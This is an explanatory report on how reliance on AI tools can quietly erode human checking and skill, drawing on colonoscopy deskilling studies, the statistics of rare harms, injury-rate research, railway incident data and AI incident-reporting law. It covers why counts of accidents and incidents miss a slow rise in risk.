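In South Korea, AI seems to have reduced workload. Using a representative survey of workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that 51.8% used generative AI for their jobs and that it cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job, and the amount saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output. This leisure is a form of spare capacity, since a worker with a free half hour can deal with an emergency. One survey can't show whether employers will later fill that time with more work.

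So the effect of AI on workload depends a lot on who gets the time it saves. Output is a poor measure of this, because it can stay level whether slack grows, as it apparently did in Korea, or disappears, as in the invented unit.

The wider literature doesn't establish how common each case is. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources on the dangers of AI for workers, 99 of which dealt with more intense work. But the review left out material that dealt only with benefits, so it can't show the balance between dangers and benefits. Most of the primary research it covered also looked at workers at a single point in time.

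### Skill as a hidden reserve

Skill is also a reserve, and staff need it most when the AI is wrong or unavailable. If a hospital's AI goes down, staff have to do its work by hand, perhaps at a volume the hospital took on only because it had the AI. They would then need both spare time and the skill to work without the AI, after a long period in which neither seemed necessary.

People have written about deskilling, the loss of skill through relying on automation, far more than they have measured it. Schulte and colleagues found 35 sources on fading skills, but only nine were primary research. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills.

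That study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

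*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined past records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The study compared their AI-free procedures from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

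Before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most.

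The study has no control group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free slots for other patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the AI on. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the records don't include how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The study therefore can't fully separate a loss of skill from a change in workload.

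Chance could also explain the decline. The rate fell the most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7%, and an unusually good three months is usually followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, so the doctors may have been missing mostly less dangerous growths, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

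Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with almost three decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's markings and searched less thoroughly when there were none. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may give more attention to other parts, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish researchers replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

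### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial from Norway, found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one 5-millimetre or larger polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

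| Doctors and measure | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this range, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones doctors are most likely to miss. Since AI didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, perhaps they never relied on it much.

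The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Among the experienced Norwegians, the average procedure in the last phase took place about four months after the average procedure with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone, in which case both results could be right. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden outage, because its doctors would have been using the AI the day before.

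Other evidence also points away from a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and linked training with AI to better results in their later colonoscopies. The one worrying study has serious confounders, and the few reassuring ones are small or measure something slightly different. A short-term drop in skill among people who currently use AI seems plausible, but a permanent one has little support so far.

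### What the centres would have seen with the AI always on

If the four Polish centres had used AI for every patient, as a hospital that buys such a system might well do, their detection rate would have gone from 28.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues found that this change was not statistically significant after adjustment. If managers had instead compared days with and without AI in the same winter, they would have seen a rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. They would probably have credited the AI with an improvement of about three points, although a gap that size could easily be chance in samples this small.

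The six-point decline appears only in a comparison of AI-free work before and after the AI arrived. The centres could make that comparison because a trial needed AI-free days for its control group. Budzyń and colleagues add that a similar decline may have inflated the benefit of AI measured in trials. An analysis of 20 randomised trials found that detection was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI, but if the doctors in those trials searched less well on their AI-free days, some of that difference came from a decline in the control group.

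van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, which would require routine tests with the AI switched off.

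## Why counts of accidents and incidents cannot show a slow rise in risk

By month 24, the invented hospital unit lets through almost four times as many AI errors as in month 1, whether because its staff trust the AI more or because they have less time to check it. Managers who judge safety by counting harmed patients would probably miss this change, even if staff recognised and reported every harm, which no real hospital achieves. Harms are so rare that the count depends mostly on luck.

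### The arithmetic of rare harms

In month 1, 19 wrong recommendations get past the staff, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of harming a patient, so the expected number of harms is 19 × 0.0005 = 0.0095. In month 24, 73 get past the staff, and the expected number is 0.0365. The unit would harm a patient about once every nine years at the first rate and about once every 27 months at the second.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k events in a period when the average is λ, provided that the events occur independently of each other:

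P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. If a workplace averages one injury a year, the formula gives a 37% chance of no injuries in a given year, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. The workplace could easily have two injuries one year and none the next even if nothing about it changed.

The chance of seeing no events is e^(−λ), where λ is the sum of the expected harms for each month of the unit's two years of decline. The checking rate falls in equal steps from 0.9 to 0.3, so it averages 0.6, and staff stop 54% of errors on average (0.6 × 0.9). That leaves 46 of the 100 errors a month, or 1,104 over 24 months, which gives 1,104 × 0.0005 = 0.55 expected harms.

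| Over 24 months | Checking stays at 90% | Checking falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Chance of no harms | 80% | 58% |
| Chance of one harm | 18% | 32% |
| Chance of two or more | 2% | 11% |

The most likely result is therefore a record with no harms in both cases. If a manager initially thinks it equally likely that checking has held up and that it has collapsed in this way, two years without a harm should lower her estimate of the probability of collapse only from 50% to 42%. One harm should raise it to 64%, which is still far from proof.

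A shortcut called the rule of three shows how little a record without harms can rule out. If the expected number of events is 3, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. So when no events have occurred in n trials, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. After 24 months without a harm, the unit's rate could be as high as 3/24 = 0.125 a month, which is 13 times the rate it started with and more than three times the rate it ended with. The unit would need about 26 years without a harm to show in this way that its rate was no higher than in month 1.

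### How long a fourfold rise takes to show

Suppose checking stays at 30% from now on, and the managers keep counting until they can be reasonably sure that the rate has gone up. A common standard allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires at least an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's "power").

The managers first choose how many harms will trigger the alarm, say five. At the new rate of 0.0365 harms a month, the chance of seeing five or more reaches 80% once the expected number is 6.72, which takes 6.72 / 0.0365 = 184 months. Over the same period, the old rate would produce 1.75 harms on average, and five or more about 3% of the time, so the alarm also meets the false-alarm limit. An alarm set at four harms would need only 151 months, but it would go off by mistake nearly 6% of the time.

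The managers therefore have to wait a little over 15 years, by which time the hospital would probably have replaced the AI several times. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that they know the old rate exactly, and the unit would have needed decades of records to measure it. AI errors may also come in clusters, since one bad software update can produce the same wrong dose for many patients, and clustering makes counts vary more than the Poisson formula assumes.

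A hospital doesn't have to wait for statistical significance before it acts. A good investigation of the first harm might find that nobody had checked the recommendation and that people on the unit seldom do. But the average wait for that first harm is 27 months at the new rate, and the warning comes from the investigation's findings rather than from the count, which has only gone from zero to one.

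### Injury rates in construction

Real companies make decisions based on counts that are almost as small. For nearly 50 years, US firms have measured safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). This is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Companies use the rate to choose contractors, evaluate managers and decide whether a safety programme has worked.

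In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) tested whether a company's past total recordable incident rate (TRIR) predicts its future rate. Ten construction companies gave them monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. For each company, the researchers fitted several statistical models to past rates, chose the best one, and tested how well it predicted rates that weren't used to fit it. The best models predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and the researchers concluded that the rate is "96% to 98% random". Past rates had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months of data.

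They also used the Poisson distribution to work out how precise a rate can be. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours would report a rate of 1.00, but its true rate could plausibly lie between 0.18 and 5.66. An increase to two injuries in the next 200,000 hours would not be statistically significant. To justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

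The precision figures follow from arithmetic that anyone can check. The 96% to 98% figure is less certain, because what a model fails to predict may be due to chance or to something real that the model leaves out, such as a change in the kind of building work. The study also reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right. Spread over ten companies and 15 years, that would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each company. A total in the billions would be plausible.

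A construction firm typically has several recordable injuries a year, but the hospital unit is expected to have only one harm every few years. The unit's count is therefore a much weaker guide to changes in risk than the firm's.

### When accidents become too rare to learn from

This problem is worst in very safe industries, as the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001). *A Risk Management Framework for a Complex Adaptive Transport System* (Nisula, 2018) summarises his argument. "Ultra-safe" systems, such as scheduled airlines and European railways, have around one disastrous accident per ten million operations. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would average 27 years between disasters. If its risk tripled, the average would still be nine years.

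According to Amalberti, very safe systems lose the information that once helped them improve. When accidents are common, many share a cause, such as an engine part that keeps failing, which engineers can find and fix. The accidents that remain in a very safe system tend to come from unusual combinations of factors, none of which is a serious breakdown or error by itself, so incident reports become less useful for predicting them. Because so little goes wrong, nobody can tell which safety measures are working, and the organisation keeps adding rules without evidence for removing any. Decisions about safety then become political and favour short-term measures.

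Amalberti goes further and argues that, beyond some point, removing incidents can make accidents more likely. Small failures keep people in practice at recognising trouble and recovering from it, so he would tolerate and monitor a certain number of them. In *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* (2013), he adds that the last accidents of a very safe system are exceptional ones, which the system partly causes by becoming too rigid.

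The first part of this argument is close to a mathematical truth, since rare events provide little data. The claim that fewer incidents can mean more danger is harder to establish. It fits the finding that people are worse at spotting things they rarely see, but a falling incident count could equally mean the work has become safer. Telling the two apart requires other evidence about risk, and there is little of it in a very safe system.

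### The Norwegian railways

Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, tested these ideas on Norway's main railway lines. From 1962 to 2011 the railways had two major accidents, which killed 27 people in 1975 and 19 in 2000. No passenger died in 19 of the 50 years. Any estimate of current risk therefore depends heavily on which years it includes. Based on the 20 years to 2011, driving a car was about five times as deadly as taking the train. Based on only the last ten of those years, it was about 35 times as deadly. Almost all the difference comes from the crash in 2000.

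With so few accidents to count, the railways began collecting incident reports in the 1990s. The number of reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, and Elvik and Voll offer three ways to interpret this:

- The railways became more dangerous, and more things were going wrong.
- The railways became safer, because staff were more alert and dealt with hazards before they could do damage.
- The hazards hardly changed, and staff simply reported things that they would once have let pass.

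To choose between them, Elvik and Voll divided the number of accidents by the number of reports. This ratio fell steeply until 2007, then levelled off or perhaps rose slightly. They took the fall as a sign of better hazard control, but the ratio would also fall if staff filed more reports about the same hazards. The number of accidents was unusually low from 2006 to 2009 and rose in the next two years, which could be a real deterioration or a return to normal. Elvik and Voll call the evidence inconclusive, so ten years of data, during which reports rose nearly sixfold, did not show whether risk on the railways had gone up or down.

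One problem is that the reports mix very different events, including burnt-out light bulbs, cracked windows and trains that stopped before every carriage had reached the platform. Even events in an alarming category can be mostly harmless. Trains passed signals at danger almost 700 times a year from 2006 to 2011, but often the signal was faulty and the track ahead was clear, or a traffic manager had changed the signal too late for the driver to stop. Thousands of these events after 2000 led to no collisions.

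Meanwhile, at least some drivers had changed how they drove. Most Norwegian lines have automatic train control (ATC), which applies the brakes if a train approaches a red signal too fast. Engineers designed it as a backup for drivers who miss a signal, but some drivers came to use it for ordinary stops. One told interviewers that "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping". Incident figures don't show this change, because the train still stops before the signal and the driver has nothing to report. But if the automatic brakes failed, a driver who was waiting for them would start braking late. Reliance on an AI system could grow in the same way, without appearing in incident figures.

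The evidence for this habit comes from a small set of interviews, and nobody knows how widespread it was. Elvik and Voll's other example is the Alnabru freight yard in Oslo, where the rules required staff to set the parking brake on any train that stood for more than four hours. The staff didn't know the rule existed and had never followed it. On 24 March 2010 an operator released the track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled uncontrolled down to the harbour. Until then, the yard had run for nearly 40 years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, such a record is compatible with a serious accident every 13 years or so, so nobody could have told from it whether working without the parking brake was safe.

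### Counting smaller incidents instead

*Motivations for Incident Reporting* explains that near misses and minor mishaps are frequent enough to support statistical analysis that organisations can't reliably perform on accidents. But a count of small events can warn of large ones only if the two share causes.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made this assumption famous in the 1930s. He estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers usually draw the ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the proportions are fixed and the causes are the same, a company that reduces the number of accidents without injuries will also reduce the number of major injuries.

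There are good reasons to believe this of some events, such as near collisions between aircraft, which differ from accidents only in the result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concentrates on such events. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Commission's staff screen the reports that power plants have to file. They pick out events that could have led to something worse, leaving out trivial ones such as a burnt-out bulb in a car park, and analyse how severe each one was.

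Elvik and Voll's figures also give the triangle some support. Over 50 years, the rate of all railway accidents, most of them minor, fell by more than 80%. Fatal train accidents became rarer too, from 14 in the first 15 years to nine in the next 35. But half a century of investment in better track and signals could have reduced both separately, so this doesn't prove that minor and fatal accidents had the same causes.

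The evidence against the triangle looks strong at first. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They also report that airline passengers face a higher risk of dying on carriers that report fewer incidents. They add the example of the 2010 blowout at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people after six supposedly incident-free years. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths at the ten construction companies.

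Dekker and Pitzer conclude that the idea of a common cause has no empirical support, "or at least a very troubled empirical basis". The weaker version seems right. Near misses are very unlikely to protect people from dying, so the Finnish and airline results probably reflect differences in reporting. An airline whose pilots report everything will have a worse record than one whose pilots keep quiet, but may well be safer. The construction result has a different problem. If the injury rate is almost entirely due to chance, it can't correlate strongly with deaths, or with anything else, even if injuries and deaths have exactly the same causes. Deaths are also rarer than injuries, so their numbers are even noisier.

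The Macondo blowout is a better argument that minor and major accidents have separate causes. Measures that prevent slips and cut fingers on a drilling rig do little to control the pressure in an oil well, so a rig could be good at preventing minor injuries while neglecting well pressure. It is reasonable to treat small events as warnings of large ones when they are earlier stages of the same kind of accident. A count that combines all minor events mostly tracks the most common kinds.

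By this standard, unchecked AI errors seem worth counting. In the invented unit, the triangle holds by construction, since each harm comes with an average of 1,999 harmless errors that got past the staff in the same way. If someone could count those errors, the managers would see the rise almost immediately. Even if only 1% of them came to light, say because a pharmacist happened to look at a chart later, the managers would detect the new rate in about nine months instead of 15 years.

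But the managers can count only the errors that people notice, which depends on how closely they look. If the share of uncaught errors that came to light fell from 1% to 0.26% over the same two years, the number of reports would stay the same while risk nearly quadrupled. The unit might instead count each error that staff catch as a near miss, as most reporting schemes would encourage. But staff catch fewer errors as they check less, so recorded near misses would drop by two thirds as the danger rose, much like the inverse relationship in Finland.

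More data can't solve this problem. Random variation matters less as the count grows, but if the people whose attention is fading also produce the reports, a larger count only gives a more precise measure of how many incidents they notice and report, not of how many occur.

### What counts do well

Counts are much more useful when the numbers are large. Norway's railways had 169 accidents of all kinds in 1962 and 43 in 2001, although trains were running slightly further. That is too large a fall to plausibly be luck. An organisation can use a long series like this to confirm a big improvement or deterioration, though it may have to wait years to do so.

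Pooling records from many units can shorten the wait. If 100 hospital units like the invented one all declined together, a national regulator pooling their records would expect 55 harms over the two years instead of 23. Once checking had settled at 30%, the test that takes one unit 15 years would take the regulator less than two months. This is a strong argument for pooling data on AI systems that many hospitals use, but it depends on every hospital recognising its harms and connecting them with the AI. The total also wouldn't show which units had stopped checking. Even Hallowell and colleagues, who want companies to stop comparing themselves by injury rates, accept that the rates can be used to compare whole industries over long periods.

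Accidents and incidents can also reveal hazards that nobody thought to measure. In 1993 a Norwegian driver drove off in a heavy diesel locomotive with the parking brake on. After about ten kilometres he noticed smoke, stopped, climbed out and released the brake. The locomotive started rolling backwards before he could get back on, and a few kilometres later it hit a local train and killed several people. That year's statistics count this as one collision, but the details show that a brake meant to stop trains from rolling away had helped cause a runaway. A railway that only measured how often staff set the brake would have had no reason to look for this hazard.

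## What has to happen before a change becomes a report

Even the estimate that the invented unit would need 15 years to detect a fourfold rise assumes that every harm gets counted. For that to happen, somebody has to notice that something went wrong, judge it worth reporting, name a cause, and file the report under a category where a later reader can find it. Warnings get lost at each of these four steps, and a slow change gives people little evidence to work with at any of them.

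### Noticing

The most direct evidence on noticing comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in which 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

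Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline.

In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so answering correctly meant rejecting the AI's advice. Participants did this in 58% of cases, but random guessing would have produced 50%, so some of those rejections were probably luck. Most participants still reported no decline. People can evidently disagree with an AI repeatedly without concluding that it has got worse.

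Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. This didn't help, although many researchers have hoped it would keep people thinking for themselves. In the last block, those who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they were switching from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. But Kunar's students found more cancers when they searched before seeing the computer's markings, so the benefit may depend on the task.

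Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their answers fell before their trust in the system did. A doctor who thinks she is having a bad day sees no fault in the system to report. Average trust eventually fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so the ratings researchers collected every five cases showed a change that most participants didn't mention.

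The experiment has limits. It compressed a total collapse into 40 cases, always in the same order, and the mismatched pictures may account for part of the final drop. Participants had no patient in front of them, no other test results and no competing work. Staff on real wards have months to notice a problem, but they are also interrupted, and the decline is likely to be much smaller. In the invented unit, the average nurse caught less than one error a month even after the AI's error rate rose fivefold.

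Also, the participants only had to notice a change in the AI. In the invented unit, the staff's habits change while the AI stays the same, so the staff would have to notice their own habits. Some of the people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* did so only in hindsight.

Technology can make hazards even harder to notice. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who develop, use or regulate healthcare AI in England. He calls it "hazard masking" when technical features accidentally hide a hazard, and "invisible automation" when there are only weak arrangements to keep people aware of what an automated system is doing. A dosing tool that fills in a plausible number when a patient's weight is missing would be an example of hazard masking, because a nurse who saw a blank box would have weighed the patient.

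### Judging it worth reporting

Staff report only a small share of the harm around them. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals. The most thorough was a structured record review, in which trained reviewers searched each patient's file for "triggers", such as an antidote or an order to stop a medicine, and then investigated whether the patient had come to harm. Two doctors reviewed their findings.

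The researchers found 393 adverse events using the three methods: 354 through record review, 35 through an automated screen of discharge codes, and four through the hospitals' own reporting systems. At one hospital, a separate team examined all the available information on the same patients and estimated that record review had identified 95% of those who suffered harm, while voluntary reports had identified none.

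The low reporting rate is better explained by what Classen and colleagues counted than by neglect, which is unlikely because these hospitals all had well-established safety programmes. The study included any injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, even if no one could have prevented it. Staff may reasonably not regard a known side effect as an incident. The 1% figure therefore exaggerates how many avoidable errors go unreported, though perhaps not by much.

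More recent figures show hospitals missing a smaller share of harms. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US health department identified harms among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018, and asked the hospitals whether they had recorded them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 harms were missing from every reporting and surveillance system, 94 (35%) were present, and the rest were unclear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. TechTarget reports that in 2012 the OIG had found that hospitals missed 86% of harms.

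Increased staff reporting may explain little of the improvement. Hospitals had most often found the 94 harms through record reviews (54%) or real-time monitoring (40%), neither of which depends on someone deciding to fill in a form. For 46% of the missed harms, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, and for another 18% it wasn't standard practice to record it. Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harms than temporary ones.

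Hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating harms they did capture. They thought that the harm wasn't preventable, that they already knew the cause, or that it was a known risk of the treatment. An AI error could easily pass for a known risk, because everyone on the ward knows the tool is sometimes wrong. A skipped check is even less likely to prompt a report, because it isn't itself a harm and doesn't look like a lapse if the whole ward skips checks.

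The shortage of investigations matters because an investigation might reveal that nobody on the unit checks any more. Of the 48 captured harms for which the OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17, or 35%. If those 48 are typical, hospitals investigated about one in eight of all harms (35% captured × 35% of those investigated). Once checking has fallen to 30%, the invented unit harms a patient about every 27 months, so with one harm in eight investigated, the average wait for an investigation would be 18 years. A death from a wrong dose would probably get more attention than the average harm in the OIG's sample, but even if the hospital investigated half of the unit's harms, the average wait would be more than four years.

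Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation, but largely without the trained investigators who make it useful there. An airline can learn a lot from a single vague report if someone investigates it. A hospital that mainly files and counts reports needs them to be complete, which they never are, and it can't tell whether a falling count means a problem has gone away or staff have stopped noticing it. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to a critique by Macrae, comes from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from general practice and similar services in England and Wales. They agree that simply aiming for more reports won't fix under-reporting, but they think analysts can learn a good deal from the text of the reports.

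### What the law requires people to report

Laws can take some of this judgement away from staff by defining what companies and hospitals must report. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment and many that are part of regulated products. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

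- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A steady fall in human checking can't meet this definition until it leads to harm. If a patient dies after a nurse follows a wrong AI recommendation without checking it, the word "indirectly" probably brings the death within the definition. The provider would still have to find out about the death and establish that the AI was at least reasonably likely to have played a part.

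A hospital's dosing tool may also count as a medical device. For AI systems that are medical devices, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the EU's separate rules on devices. Those rules come closer to testing for slow change, because they require manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. But this still relies on a count of incidents that somebody noticed, so like any such count, it would miss a decline in checking.

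The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Article 73 duties. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on how to apply them, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same date. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) described the rules due to take effect in August 2026 as transparency rules. The duty to report may therefore not yet bind most providers of high-risk systems.

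Even a conspicuous event can be hard to classify under the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Article 72 of the Act is more promising because it applies even when no event has occurred. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. To comply, the system must allow people to oversee it effectively, which includes staying aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. A provider could reasonably conclude that it should track how often users open the underlying data or override a recommendation. But the Act doesn't name these measures, and a provider would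 often need the hospital's cooperation to collect them. A provider might also be reluctant to collect data that could show its customers had stopped checking.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they recurred. The second duty can apply before anyone is hurt, but wouldn't apply in the invented unit. A device malfunctions when it fails to perform as intended, and a tool sold as 99% accurate is performing as intended when it gets one recommendation in a hundred wrong. It isn't a malfunction either when staff check the tool's recommendations less. After a death, the manufacturer would have to file a report even if the nurse was at fault, because the FDA includes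 user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm.

Some clinical software is exempt from these rules. US law doesn't treat certain decision-support tools as medical devices if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for the tool's recommendations and the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption makes sense as long as clinicians do review the recommendations. If they gradually stop, the tool becomes riskier, but this change doesn't require anyone to file a device report.

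A legal duty to report harm also doesn't guarantee a report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that US hospitals had captured 94 of the harms in its sample. Federal and state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of those 94 to outside authorities, and they reported five.

### Naming a cause

Suppose the unit's AI recommends three times the right dose. A nurse gives it without checking, and by evening the patient is in intensive care. The hospital will probably record a medication error, since its rules required her to check. If the hospital suspects the software, the manufacturer may test the tool, find that it is still right 99 times in 100 and record no fault. Both records would be accurate, but even together they wouldn't show that the nurse's colleagues check only three recommendations in ten.

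Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a case where the totals made the problem obvious, though each decision might have looked defensible. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people sitting English tests for immigrants to the UK. ETS declared a flagged test invalid only if two members of staff agreed. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have alerted anyone who saw the figure. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann points out that biases in human review are hard to detect from individual decisions but easier to see across a large set. Because an incident report covers one decision, it is unlikely to reveal such a bias.

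Blaming the person can also hide the pressure they were under. US doctors and pharmacists use NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. In many states the law requires them to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that prescribers who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and patients with a real need have gone without medication. Each refusal looks like a clinician's own decision, and the pressure not to override the software becomes visible only when someone examines the conditions under which many clinicians work.

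### Coding the report

People who enter reports in a database must choose from its list of causes, which partly determines what later readers find. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected more than 1,200 incidents since 2020, mostly from news coverage. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 by how the harm came about and linked 89 to AI failures (errors, malfunctions or bias). "Failures of human oversight" is a separate category, and one incident can belong to several categories.

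Crashes involving driver-assistance systems are hard to classify as either AI failure or failed oversight, and Hoffmann uses them as examples of both. US investigators found many crashes in which the automation handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Readers of a crash report would blame the driver if it recorded only who was in control at impact, or the car if it recorded only which system had been steering until then. Neither report would show that the driver had stopped routinely watching the road weeks earlier.

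De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used the same database and reached a very different result. They asked workers and developers which traits an AI should have for particular tasks, such as being practical or imaginative. They then used a language model to judge whether the AI in each incident had the opposite trait from the one workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without that opposite trait. On this basis, they attributed 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between the AI and workers' needs, and 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices.

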